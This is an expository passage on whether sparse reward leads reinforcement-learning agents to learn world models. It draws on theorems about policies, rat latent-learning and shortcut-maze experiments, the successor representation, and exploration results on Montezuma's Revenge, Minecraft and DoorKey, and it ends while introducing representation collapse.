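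In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes, but it often got stuck in loops on the pen-and-paper task. This agent also planned with an explicit model built from random experience. The result fits the idea that an agent's knowledge can be accurate along the routes it uses and poor elsewhere. One would expect the same pattern from training on a single distant reward.

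### One sparse goal against many goals

In these theorems, a sparse reward for opening the door is a single goal, which forces an agent to model very little of its world. Suppose that wrong moves in the fixed lock return the agent to the start, so that it can always try again. An agent that has memorised its 40-bit list has a failure rate of zero on this twenty-move task. The list uses only 20 of the room's 80 combinations of state and action. If the other 60 led to different states, the same list would still be optimal, so no observer could recover their effects from the policy.

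Dense reward would change nothing here, because the same list would remain the best policy even if a designer rewarded the agent for every right move. Sparse reward also does not weaken the theorem for an agent with many goals. If the agent places all the either-or bets well, its policy determines the transition probabilities, whether training rewarded it at every step or only at the end. Even an extremely rare reward can come from a shallow goal. On the keypad where one code in a trillion opens the door at once, the goal concerns only the next step, and perfect performance on every goal of that kind would still not constrain the transition probabilities.

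Changing the room's layout at each attempt still leaves the agent with only one goal. The rule of following arrows on the floor succeeds in every layout and contains no information about where the other moves lead. According to Richens and colleagues, a related 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which others. That result also depends on the range of demands placed on the agent, and following arrows would not meet them all.

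Having many goals also does not force an agent to hold a world model if the goals are undemanding. With no deadline, an agent that wanders at random eventually visits every state, so it is certain to achieve every goal of the form "reach the key eventually, then the door eventually" without knowing anything about the room. The goals in the proofs are harder because the agent has to commit to a prediction about the results before it acts, and it fails if the prediction is wrong. Few designers train agents on goals like these. Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks would probably also force a world model, but they leave identifying them to future work. Discounting reward would penalise the random wanderer, but this kind of time penalty might invalidate the proof for hidden states.

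The theorems also assume that the agent already performs well, and they describe what it must have learned to do so. The rarity of reward mainly affects whether training gets the agent to that level. If reward is rare for each of a thousand goals, the agent may learn none of them. A defender of the link between sparse reward and world models could point out that an agent may well have to practise many intermediate goals before it can reach a distant reward, and that relabelling failed attempts as successes at other goals is an easy way to supply this practice. But in that case the variety of the practice goals explains the world model, and the same goals combined with a dense final reward should produce one too.

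### Information in a policy and a model in use

Even where the theorems apply, they concern what an observer can recover from a policy. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model is present in the policy and make no claim about whether the agent plans with it. A lookup table illustrates the difference. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 tries, $k$ ranges from 0 to 25, which gives 52,000 either-or goals. An agent could store "left" or "right" for each goal, plus 400 entries that give the next move from every state toward every destination. It would then choose correctly every time without predicting or comparing anything, and an observer could still calculate the probabilities from its choices.

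Such a table has an implicit world model, since its policy yields predictions about the environment. It does no decision-time planning, so it is not a mesa-optimizer. Storing 52,000 answers is, however, an inefficient way to represent 2,000 probabilities. A network of limited size, or one that must handle goals absent from its training, might do better with something closer to an explicit model. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how networks learn and generalise, and the theorems make no assumptions about that.

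An observer can also read too much into behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that one can use older theorems about rational choice to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer therefore needs independent evidence of how well the agent performs before trusting the recovered model as a description of the environment. To find out whether the agent uses such a model, researchers have to look inside the network, for example by altering its internal representation of the current state and checking whether its actions change to match.

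## Animal experiments on learning a maze without reward

The theorems describe what a competent agent must know, but not when the agent learns it. In the 1920s, psychologists began testing whether rats learn a maze before they are rewarded. They let rats wander through a maze with no food in it, then put food at the end and measured how quickly the rats improved. If rats learn a maze only through reward, they should know nothing about it when the food first appears.

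Stimulus-response theory, which dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, predicted this. On this view, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and the response the animal has just made. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) reports that a favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard, connecting incoming signals to outgoing movements. A rat that has learned a maze would therefore have a list of turns, much like the agent that memorised the room in 40 bits.

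### The day the food appeared

Blodgett (1929), in *The Effect of the Introduction of Reward upon the Maze Performance of Rats*, ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. Each choice point had one branch that led onward and one blind alley, and entering a blind alley counted as an error. One group found food at the end every day. A second group first found food there on the seventh day, and a third group on the third day. Until then, these two groups were fed later, outside the maze. Their errors fell very little until they first found food in the maze, then dropped sharply. Blodgett called this *latent learning*, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

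Tolman and Honzik (1930) repeated the experiment with larger groups and a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. One group found food on every run, another never did, and a third found it from the eleventh day on. Both the never-fed and late-fed rats improved somewhat without food. By the twelfth day, the late-fed rats were doing as well as the always-fed rats, according to a Macmillan textbook caption, *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, notes that the late-fed rats went on to outperform the always-fed rats. If learning required reward, Ormrod explains, the never-fed rats should have stayed at a constant low level, and the late-fed rats should have improved from the eleventh day only as slowly as the always-fed rats had in their first days.

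The late-fed rats found the food only after finishing their eleventh run, so the twelfth was the first run it could affect. One meal had apparently improved their choices all along the route. One-step temporal-difference learning, starting from values of zero, would need fourteen meals to affect the first choice. A rule that credits the whole run at once would be faster, but it should have helped the always-fed rats just as much after their first meal, and they improved gradually. Unlike the always-fed rats, the late-fed rats already had ten days of experience in the maze when they got their first meal, so they must have learned something during those days.

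What the rats learned is less certain. They might have learned faster once they were fed because they had already lost their fear of the maze. And since the maze never changed, they could have improved by learning which turns to make, without learning its layout.

### The behaviourist replies

Clark Hull, the leading stimulus-response theorist, had an explanation for the sudden drop. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes his programme as an attempt to calculate the exact probability of each response from quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive. In the later version of the theory, these quantities multiply, and the size of the reward affects incentive, not habit. Suppose ten days without food in the maze have given the correct turn a habit strength of 0.6 and the blind alley 0.3. With an incentive of 0.1, the two tendencies are 0.06 and 0.03,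 and random variation can easily hide the difference. If a meal raises the incentive to 1, the tendencies become 0.6 and 0.3, and the rat starts to choose correctly even though its habits haven't changed.

Hull attributed incentive to *anticipatory goal responses*. A rat that has eaten in the goal box begins to make small parts of the eating response, such as licking, before it gets there. These movements produce sensations that can trigger running. Because the rat was hungry when it ate and is hungry again at the start of the next run, hunger alone can set off these responses at the first choice point. The rat can therefore have something like an expectation of food without any picture of the maze. However, hunger is just as strong in a blind alley as on the correct path, so anticipation can explain why the rat makes more use of what it knows, but not the difference between 0.6 and 0.3.

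Hull attributed the unfed rats' learning to hidden rewards. The experimenter took every rat out of the maze when it reached the end, and being returned to a familiar cage may be a relief. Correct turns come closer in time to that relief than entries into blind alleys, so they would slowly gain strength. The modest improvement of the never-fed rats fits this account. If he was right, the experiment contained a sparse reward, though a weaker one than food. Tolman's supporters could answer that a theory is hard to test if it assumes a reward at the end of every run. Even so, the objection means that the 1930 experiment shows only that rats can learn without food, which does not rule out other rewards.

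Other designs gave mixed results. Spence and Lippitt trained rats that were thirsty but not hungry in a maze with water on one side and food on the other. When the rats were later made hungry instead, they kept going to the side where they had found water. A rat with a usable map of the maze should have switched to the food side. Thistlethwaite's 1951 review of the field concluded that latent learning was real, but that whether it appeared depended on the type of experiment. Kendler and Maltzman, both defenders of stimulus-response theory, published objections the following year, and Thistlethwaite replied.

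Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found persistent errors, including the claims that the experiments had proved reinforcement unnecessary and that no behavioural theory could explain them. The two sides had more in common than the textbooks suggested. In Hull's later theory, as in Tolman's, rats could learn a good deal before food made the learning visible. The two sides still disagreed about whether some small reward was necessary and whether the rats had learned a series of turns or the layout of the maze.

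### Detours and shortcuts

An experimenter can test whether rats have learned a maze's layout or only a series of turns by making the old turns useless. In another experiment from 1930, Tolman and Honzik gave rats three routes to food, of increasing length. The shortest and middle routes shared their final stretch, while the longest bypassed it. The rats learned to take the shortest open route. Tolman and Honzik then blocked the shared stretch. A rat that switched to its next-best habit would have tried the middle route and met the same block, but most rats went straight to the longest. This suggests that they knew the two shorter routes met, although later critics questioned the experiment's controls.

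The shortcut experiment became more famous. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) admitted that Tolman's earlier talk of expectation was too vague. If "the rat expects food at this place" only meant that a hungry rat would run down the path it was trained on, expectation was just another name for habit. Under their stricter definition, a rat expects food at a place if it takes the path that points directly there when its usual path is blocked. Like the theorems about general agents, this defines knowledge by the choices made where a fixed response would fail.

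In one experiment, 56 rats learned to cross a round table, enter a walled alley and follow a winding path to food. The only light in the room was a lamp behind the food box. After five full runs, each rat found the alley blocked and eighteen new paths radiating from the table. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took the path that ended closest to where the food had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the twelve paths included in the analysis, only four or five would have taken it. Another 9% took one of the two paths nearest the old alley. In 1948 Tolman used the result as evidence that rats form a *cognitive map*, a representation of how places relate that does not depend on a particular route.

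One objection is that the rats simply ran toward the lamp. Tolman and colleagues replied that the lamp looked almost the same from the neighbouring paths, ten degrees to either side, yet only five rats took either of them. But the same result is also a problem for the idea that the rats used a map. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, explains that the neighbouring paths also led close to the food, and that only direction distinguished one path from the next. Rats guided by a map should therefore have clustered around the right direction, and they didn't.

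Attempts to repeat the result mostly failed. Kim describes a 1947 study by Gentry, Brown and Kaplan that used nearly the same maze and procedure. 37.5% of the rats chose one of the two paths beside the blocked alley, and none took the shortcut. Tolman and colleagues had suggested that more training would produce more shortcuts, but after nine extra runs still no rats took it. In 2018 Wilson and Wilson tested people in a virtual copy of the maze. Four of twenty took the shortcut when there was a light at the goal, and one of twenty did when the light was diffuse.

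Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 47 experiments from thirteen studies, including Tolman's original. Subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in 17% of the experiments, preferred paths next to the old one in 32%, and had no clear preference in 26%. Duvelle and Grieves found no satisfactory explanation for the original's very different result in its breed of rat, amount of training, scoring rules or possible smells on the paths.

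A rat that fails to take a shortcut may still have a map. It may be exploring the eighteen new paths, or it may be trying to return to a known route, which is a sensible response to a block. Duvelle and Grieves tested the second explanation. Rats trying to rejoin their old route should have preferred whichever neighbouring path was more likely to cross it, and they did not. Other species may do better at shortcuts. Kim cites a 2020 study by Harten and colleagues in which bats flew home along straight routes they had never taken, although the bats might have been using a landmark that the researchers missed. The shortcut maze is weak evidence for maps in rats, but the case for latent learning does not depend on it.

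### The successor representation

Learning which turns to make and learning the whole layout are not the only possibilities. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning: The Successor Representation*, described something in between. The *successor representation* stores, for each place, how often the animal can expect to visit every other place from there, with later visits counting for less:

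$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbf{1}(S_t = s') \;\middle|\; S_0 = s\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(S_t = s')$ is 1 if the animal is at $s'$ after $t$ steps and 0 otherwise. If reward depends only on where the animal is, the value of a place is a weighted sum:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

An animal can learn $M$ by temporal-difference learning without any reward, by treating each visit to a place as something to predict.

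In a maze with two doors, the left door opens onto a left corridor, which leads to a left box, and the right side is laid out the same way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the entries for the left door are 1 for the door itself, 0.9 for the left corridor, 0.81 for the left box and 0 for everything on the right. A rat could learn these numbers from unfed runs. If it then finds food worth 1 in the left box, the left door is immediately worth 0.81 and the right door 0. This reproduces latent learning, since one meal changes the value of every place that leads to the food.

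The rat can adjust just as easily if the food is moved to the right box. Once it has looked in both boxes, $R$ changes, and the same sum gives 0 for the left door and 0.81 for the right. An animal with only stored values would have to run from the doors again to correct them.

Next, the food stays in the left box, but the far ends of the corridors are swapped, so that the left corridor leads to the right box. The rat explores the corridors without starting from the doors. It learns the new connections, but its entries for the left door still predict the left box because it has not gone through that door since the change. It therefore still values the left door at 0.81, although the right door now leads to the food. A rat with a full transition model would combine "left door to left corridor" with "left corridor to right box" and choose correctly.

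Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*, tested people in nearly this way. Participants learned two sequences of states that ended in different amounts of money. They then started partway along each sequence and found that either the amounts or the connections had been swapped. Finally, they said which of the two original starting points they preferred. In both cases the right answer was to reverse their earlier preference. A learner using only stored values would reverse in neither case, one using a pure successor representation would reverse only when the money had moved, and one using a full model would reverse equally in both. People adjusted in both cases, but more when the money had moved. A second experiment, in which participants chose their own moves, gave a similar pattern. The researchers concluded that people probably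 either combine a successor representation with a fuller model or update the successor representation's predictions by replaying remembered experience.

A successor representation predicts where the animal's usual behaviour leads, but not what would happen if it behaved differently, so it is not a full transition model. Using it requires a weighted sum but no search. Blodgett's experiment and the larger one by Tolman and Honzik changed only the reward, so a successor representation can explain both. The detour experiment changed how the maze's paths connected, so it is better evidence of a transition model, provided its result is sound.

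### Neurons, a labyrinth and unrewarded pictures

In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported *place cells*, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. They form as a rat explores, even without food. Many neuroscientists took them as the physical basis of Tolman's map, but a cell that signals the current location is evidence only of a state map. Stachenfeld and colleagues argued in 2017 that place cells encode something closer to a successor representation. For example, on a track that a rat always runs in one direction, the region where a cell fires tends to extend backward with experience, so the cell starts firing earlier as the rat approaches. The discovery of place cells doesn't make the shortcut experiment better evidence for a map, and Duvelle and Grieves report that brain lesions and recordings from cells that track head direction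 further weaken the claim that shortcuts in this maze depend on one.

In *Mice in a Labyrinth Show Rapid Learning, Sudden Insight, and Efficient Exploration*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) avoided some of the old problems with handling by letting mice enter a dark, branching labyrinth from their home cage whenever they liked. No experimenter lifted them out at the end of a run. Half of the mice were thirsty and could find water at one of the labyrinth's 64 end points. These mice learned the route after about ten rewards, roughly a thousand times faster than mice learn in standard two-choice laboratory tasks. Many improved abruptly from one minute to the next. Mice that weren't thirsty also explored the labyrinth extensively, which suggests that animals don't need a food or water reward to gather information.

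Their results also show that simple rules may be enough for efficient exploration. A few local rules, such as a tendency to alternate left and right turns, explained most of the search, and the mice did not need to remember which parts of the labyrinth they had visited. The algorithm by Jin and colleagues similarly explores in a directed way without a model. The abrupt improvements may indicate that the mice had learned something about the layout, but a graph of behaviour cannot show whether they were planning.

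Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Pretraining in Biological Neural Networks*, recorded from tens of thousands of neurons at once in the visual areas of mice running through virtual corridors lined with images. Some mice had to tell the images apart to get water, while others saw the same images without any reward. Most of the changes in neural activity that accompanied learning the task also appeared in the unrewarded mice. Mice with this earlier exposure then learned the rewarded task faster. Only the mice trained with reward showed a signal that anticipated it. The unrewarded mice learned what things look like, which supports the general idea of latent learning but is not evidence that they learned a model of what actions do.

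### Where the capacity comes from

Artificial systems do not necessarily learn this way. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Learning: Episodic Memory Complements Parametric Learning by Enabling Flexible Reuse of Experiences*, trained agents to travel to certain objects in a maze. On the way, the agents passed other objects that were never their goals in that maze. When these objects later became the goals, the agents did badly, although their experience had contained the information they needed. They did better when the system retrieved relevant past episodes and supplied them as input. The failure suggests that an agent may store only what helps with its training goals, and that experience of an environment does not guarantee a reusable map of it. An auxiliary loss for predicting observations can also lead a network to learn about things that earn no reward.

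Latent learning provides limited evidence about sparse reward because the rats differ from these agents. A rat can learn much of a maze before food makes the knowledge useful, so it doesn't necessarily need food to build that knowledge during its life. This counts against the idea that an animal must experience rare rewards before it can acquire a map. But the experiments compared food with no food. They did not compare sparse with dense reward in animals that had to build the ability to learn from nothing. The rats already had a hippocampus, a tendency to explore and a readiness to remember places. These traits evolved, and evolution can itself be seen as an outer learning process with a rare reward. Blodgett's experiment would have had the same result whether sparse reward, dense reward or something else had favoured those traits in the rats' ancestors.

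## Results from hard-exploration games for agents trained from scratch

Unlike rats, which bring evolved abilities to a maze, a neural network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so everything it learns about a game comes from playing it. Its designers also decide exactly what rewards it gets. Since about 2015, researchers have tested such agents on a few Atari games in which points are very rare. Most of the agents that learned to score well had an exploration bonus, and several of them had no world model.

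### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known of these games is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 platform game whose first level has 24 rooms. To earn any points, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to another platform, climb down a second ladder, get past a rolling skull and climb up to a key. The key is worth 100 points, and opening a door with it is worth 300. Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

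In 2015 the agent DQN (deep Q-network) learned to play many Atari games well from screen images alone. It explored only by taking occasional random actions. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, which is more than five weeks of continuous play.

DQN may have found the key occasionally but been unable to learn from a few scattered successes, which is the difficulty Pignatelli and colleagues described. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting purely at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps. DQN chose an action every fourth frame, so it took about 50 million steps, enough for a random player to reach the key perhaps a hundred times. DQN probably got there less often, because it soon stopped acting mostly at random.

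Later agents scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge through better learning methods, without any special exploration. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists average scores of 2,500 for Ape-X and 2,061 for R2D2, compared with a human average of 4,753. Both are model-free agents that learn from many copies of the game at once.

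### Counting familiar screens

An exploration bonus changes the reward at each step from $e_t$, the game's own reward, to

$$r_t = e_t + i_t$$

where $i_t$ is larger in unfamiliar states. In a small environment, $i_t$ can depend on a count of visits, like the bonus in the algorithm by Jin and colleagues. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, explains why this fails in large ones. The agent sees so few of the possible states that most counts are still zero when training ends, and every unvisited state gets the same bonus, even if it closely resembles a familiar one.

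Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the counts with *pseudo-counts*. They trained a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens the agent has already seen. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it once more, and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. One more sighting changes the probability of a familiar screen very little, so the size of the change indicates how often the agent has seen something similar:

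$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the pseudo-count is about 0.5, so the screen is nearly new. If it rises only to 0.00101, the pseudo-count is about 100. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$, which gives 0.07 in the first case, 0.005 in the second, and 0.5 for a completely new screen.

With this bonus, the agent learned within 50 million frames to travel reliably through 15 of the 24 rooms. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, though Burda and colleagues list 3,700 for the method in their later comparison. The agent also learned partly from the full return of each attempt, which improved results with or without the bonus. Bellemare and colleagues point out that a density model ignores how one screen leads to the next, so it is not a forward model. The bonus therefore needed no predictions about the effects of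 actions.

A later method, introduced in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), estimates visit counts by training a network to average random values of +1 and −1 attached to each visit. The average of $n$ such values has an expected square of $1/n$, so the network's output can be used to estimate roughly how often the agent has been in similar states. The paper reports strong results on Montezuma's Revenge, but notes that most practitioners use other kinds of exploration.

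### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another way to detect novelty is to train a network to predict something and use its error as the bonus. Networks usually make larger errors on data unlike their training data, so the error should be high in new places and fall as the agent becomes familiar with them. A natural choice is to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. This requires a forward model, and it rewards the agent for finding situations the model gets wrong.

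The weakness of this approach is the *noisy-television problem*. Suppose the room with the key also contains a television showing random static. The forward model can never predict the next image, so the error stays high and the agent can collect a bonus forever by watching. A coin that the agent can toss repeatedly has the same effect. One solution is to reward improvement in the predictions, since predictions of static never improve. However, Burda and colleagues say such methods require a lot of computation at scale.

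Their own solution, *random network distillation* (RND), changes what the network has to predict. A *target* network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, the *predictor*, learns to produce the same numbers, and its error is the bonus. The numbers are meaningless, but the error is smaller on screens like those the predictor has trained on, so unfamiliar screens earn a larger bonus. The same screen always produces the same numbers, so there is no chance outcome to predict.

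Burda and colleagues tested this on PPO, the policy-gradient method that failed on all but the shortest combination lock. PPO averaged 2,497 points on Montezuma's Revenge without a bonus and 8,152 with RND. With a bonus based on a forward model's prediction error, and the rest of the method unchanged, the agent averaged only 400 points, the value of one key and one door, and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. In their tests, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the forward model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent into the next room. This kept the bonus high near doorways, an instance of the noisy-television problem.

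Random network distillation (RND) turns a sparse-reward task into a dense one by giving the agent a bonus for novelty at almost every step. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no reward from the game. In their best setting, four of five runs reached a top return of 6,700, and one run found 21 rooms. The agents collected keys and opened doors because doing so led to new screens. These results are good evidence that a reward for novelty produces exploration, but little evidence of what a sparse reward would produce by itself.

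The game also contains a problem that calls for planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the final room is behind two locked doors. To reach it, the agent must leave two easier doors closed and give up the points for opening them. RND agents rarely did this. They often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and in one long run an agent visited all 24 and scored 17,500. Burda and colleagues still conclude that coordinated decisions over long periods are beyond the method. An agent can thus score well above the human average without solving the part of the level that most requires planning.

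### Never Give Up, Agent57 and BYOL-Explore

Never Give Up, which Badia and colleagues published in 2020, combines RND with a memory of the current attempt. The agent receives a bonus for screens unlike those it has already seen in that attempt, so it keeps exploring even after many attempts have made the whole game familiar. To compare screens, it uses a network trained to infer which action the agent took between two observations. This favours details the agent can affect over those it can't, such as random static. Never Give Up was the first agent to score points in Pitfall!, an even harder game, without human demonstrations or hand-made features.

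Agent57, from the same year, trains a family of policies that range from mostly exploring to mostly collecting points, and learns which to use at each stage of training. It was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark.

BYOL-Explore (Guo et al., 2022) returned to predicting the effects of actions. It predicts future observations in a compact representation that it learns during training, and uses the prediction error as a reward bonus. The agent exceeded human scores on the ten hardest exploration games in Atari, which suggests that the forward-model bonus in Burda and colleagues' experiment failed because of its particular design. But BYOL-Explore does not use its model to search when it chooses a move. Go-Explore, which stores promising states and returns to them before exploring further, also far surpassed the early scores, so the results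 from 2016 and 2018 are now mainly of historical interest.

### MuZero, a planner without a bonus

MuZero (Schrittwieser et al.) learns a model and searches with it before each move. It matched the best existing program at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record for the median score across the 57 Atari games. But it scored 0.00 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0.40 on Venture, both hard-exploration games. The model-free R2D2 scored 1,970.70 on Venture. When testers started MuZero from positions that human players had reached in Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged 57.10.

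MuZero's training objective probably explains part of this. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and the moves that its own search prefers. Until the agent earns points, the correct reward and value are zero everywhere. The model can therefore predict both without representing the key, the ladders or the skull, and the search compares sequences of moves that all appear worthless. MuZero explores inside its search tree, but in the game itself it explores only by choosing partly at random among the searched moves.

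But this cannot be the whole explanation, because MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, and a random player would have found the key thousands of times in that many frames. Either the policy MuZero learned early in training kept it away from the key, or its training did not make use of the times it found the key. A built-in planner therefore does not guarantee that an agent will find a rare reward or learn from it.

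### World models and bonuses compared

The table groups the agents by whether their designers gave them a world model and an exploration bonus. The numbers are average scores on Montezuma's Revenge.

| | No exploration bonus | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | PPO 2,497; Ape-X 2,500; R2D2 2,061 | Pseudo-counts 3,700; RND 8,152 |
| World model | MuZero 0 | PPO with forward-model bonus 400; BYOL-Explore above the human average |

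A good bonus seems to matter more than a world model on this game. Both model-free agents with a bonus beat all the agents without one, while the only planner scored zero. But a bonus can also hurt, since PPO did worse with the forward-model bonus than with none.

Only the three PPO agents come from one set of experiments, and the rest differ in many ways besides the model and the bonus. MuZero had about ten times as many frames as RND, and R2D2 nearly twenty times as many, so the amount of play cannot explain why RND beat MuZero. RND also played a harder version of the game, in which actions were randomly repeated. The discount factor may have contributed to RND's advantage. RND's scores improved greatly when Burda and colleagues raised the factor for game rewards from 0.99 to 0.999, which means a reward 300 steps ahead counts for 74% of its full value instead of 5%. MuZero used 0.997.

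A single game is also a narrow basis for comparison. Burda and colleagues found that results varied widely between repeated runs, and they suggest that early choices, such as leaving the first room by the left or the right, can determine how a run turns out. On Private Eye, another game with sparse rewards, MuZero scored about 15,300, ahead of R2D2 (5,323) and RND (8,666). The table has no results for MuZero with an exploration bonus.

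Even if the table's comparisons were perfectly controlled, they would not settle whether sparse rewards select for world models and planning, because an agent in the top row could have an implicit world model. An agent has little need for one in Montezuma's Revenge, since the rooms are the same in every game. Randomly repeating the agent's actions makes a memorised list of moves unreliable, but the agent could still learn a good action for each screen.

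### Using a model to look for novelty

The table also has no agent that uses its model both to find new places and to work out how to reach them, as Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) does. The bonuses described so far reward an agent after it has reached something new. Plan2Explore trains several networks to predict the next state and treats their disagreement as a sign of novelty. It trains a policy on imagined experience to reach states where the networks are likely to disagree, so it can aim for places it has never visited. Random static causes it less trouble because, with enough experience, all the networks predict the same average image, and their disagreement disappears even though their errors remain.

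Sekar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that learned from camera images. The agents first explored without task reward, then learned particular tasks with little or no further practice. The procedure resembles Blodgett's experiment with rats, except that the designers built the model, the novelty reward and the planning into the agents.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3 (Hafner et al., *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, 2025), which has a world model and no exploration bonus, did succeed in Minecraft, a building game with a new landscape in each world. It learns to predict observations and rewards in a compact representation. During training it plans on imagined sequences, but it then acts without searching. Unlike MuZero, it also learns to reconstruct the images it sees, so its model can improve before the agent has earned any reward.

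To obtain a diamond, the agent has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron and make an iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond, once per attempt. They also gave small rewards and penalties for changes in health. Over a full 36,000-step attempt, milestone rewards arrived at most once every 3,000 steps on average. The reward was sparse by this measure, but the milestones divided the route to the diamond into shorter tasks, much as a reward for the key splits the twenty-move room into two. Blocks also broke faster than in the normal game.

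All the trained DreamerV3 agents found diamonds in Minecraft within 100 million steps. Some model-free agents with the same rewards got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. This is stronger evidence for the value of a world model than MuZero's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge is against it, because the Minecraft agents shared a task and a reward. The Minecraft worlds also vary, so memorizing a fixed list of moves wouldn't work. But DreamerV3 differs from the model-free agents in other ways besides its world model, and this result doesn't show whether it could have found a diamond if the diamond had been the only thing rewarded.

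Dreamer 4, from 2025, obtained diamonds without practising in the game. It learned a world model from recordings of people playing and then trained its policy inside that model. Because the human players had already done the exploring, their recordings contained examples of the rare events that an agent starting from scratch has to find for itself. The result shows how much a model can do with such examples, but not how an agent first finds them.

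NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, generates new dungeons for every playthrough, so memorised routes are useless. Winning takes tens of thousands of moves, so researchers usually reward agents with the in-game score, which grows as they explore and fight. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, hand-written programs beat the neural networks, and no entry came close to winning the game. Varied levels and a distant goal were evidently not enough for the training methods of the time to produce a capable planner.

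### The same tasks with dense and sparse reward

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with several model-free methods on the same tasks, using both dense and sparse reward. They used QMIX, a method for training teams, on four battle scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft. With dense reward, QMIX won 95% of the battles between eight marines and nine, and 70% of those between three ranged units and five melee units. It won few or none in the other two scenarios. With sparse reward, it won no battles in any of the four.

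In DoorKey, which is close to the room used as an example throughout, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. DQN never solved the original task, which gives a reward only at the end. When Zhang and colleagues added intermediate rewards, DQN's success rate rose to just 12%, so the lack of such rewards was not its only difficulty.

In the same experiments, a coding agent based on a large language model read the games' source code, which Zhang and colleagues call a *readable world model*, and wrote programs to play them. With sparse reward, the programs succeeded in every DoorKey test and won at least 99% of battles on three of the StarCraft maps. On the map with eight marines, their win rate fell from 85% to 56%. This suggests that knowing how an environment works can largely replace frequent reward, although the agent also had extensive knowledge from its earlier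 training and did just as well on DoorKey without the source code. The agent is not an example of sparse reward causing a network to acquire a world model.

The comparison of rewards supports the view that sparse reward can stop learning altogether. It cannot test whether sparse reward favours planners among successful agents, because the model-free learners never succeeded under sparse reward on the StarCraft maps or DoorKey. On the original DoorKey task, all three DreamerV3 runs reached an 80% success rate, after an average of 400,000 steps, while DQN failed to reach it within 10 million. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since DQN still failed when it could see the whole room. DreamerV3's advantage could come from its predictions of future observations, its practice on imagined experience, or other differences between the two designs.

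## Ablation experiments on reward signals and predictive losses

In an *ablation* experiment, researchers remove one part of an agent, retrain it and compare the scores. This can help identify which of the many differences between agents such as DreamerV3 and DQN matter. Some of these experiments suggest that training on rare rewards can make a network worse than an untrained one by destroying its ability to tell one state from another. Designers often prevent this by training the network to predict something besides reward.

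### What a long run of zeros does to a network

The earlier calculations stored values in a table that started at zero, so an agent that never found the reward never changed. A neural network starts with random weights, so its first predictions are wrong. In the room with the key, it might predict a return of 0.3 in one state and −0.1 in the next. Temporal-difference learning then moves these predictions toward zero, which is the correct value as long as the agent never opens the door.

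A network's last layer multiplies each *feature*, a number describing the current state, by a weight and adds up the results. Training can bring this output to zero by shrinking the weights or the features. If only the weights shrink, the features still differ between states, and new weights can use those differences once a reward arrives. If the features shrink to zero, those differences are lost, a failure that Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) call *representation collapse* in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*.

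To measure it, they put the features of $n$ sampled states in a matrix $\Phi$, with one row per state and one column per feature. The *feature rank* counts the singular values of the scaled matrix that exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\rho = \left|\left\{\sigma \in \mathrm{SVD}\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,\Phi\right) : \sigma > \varepsilon\right\}\right|$$

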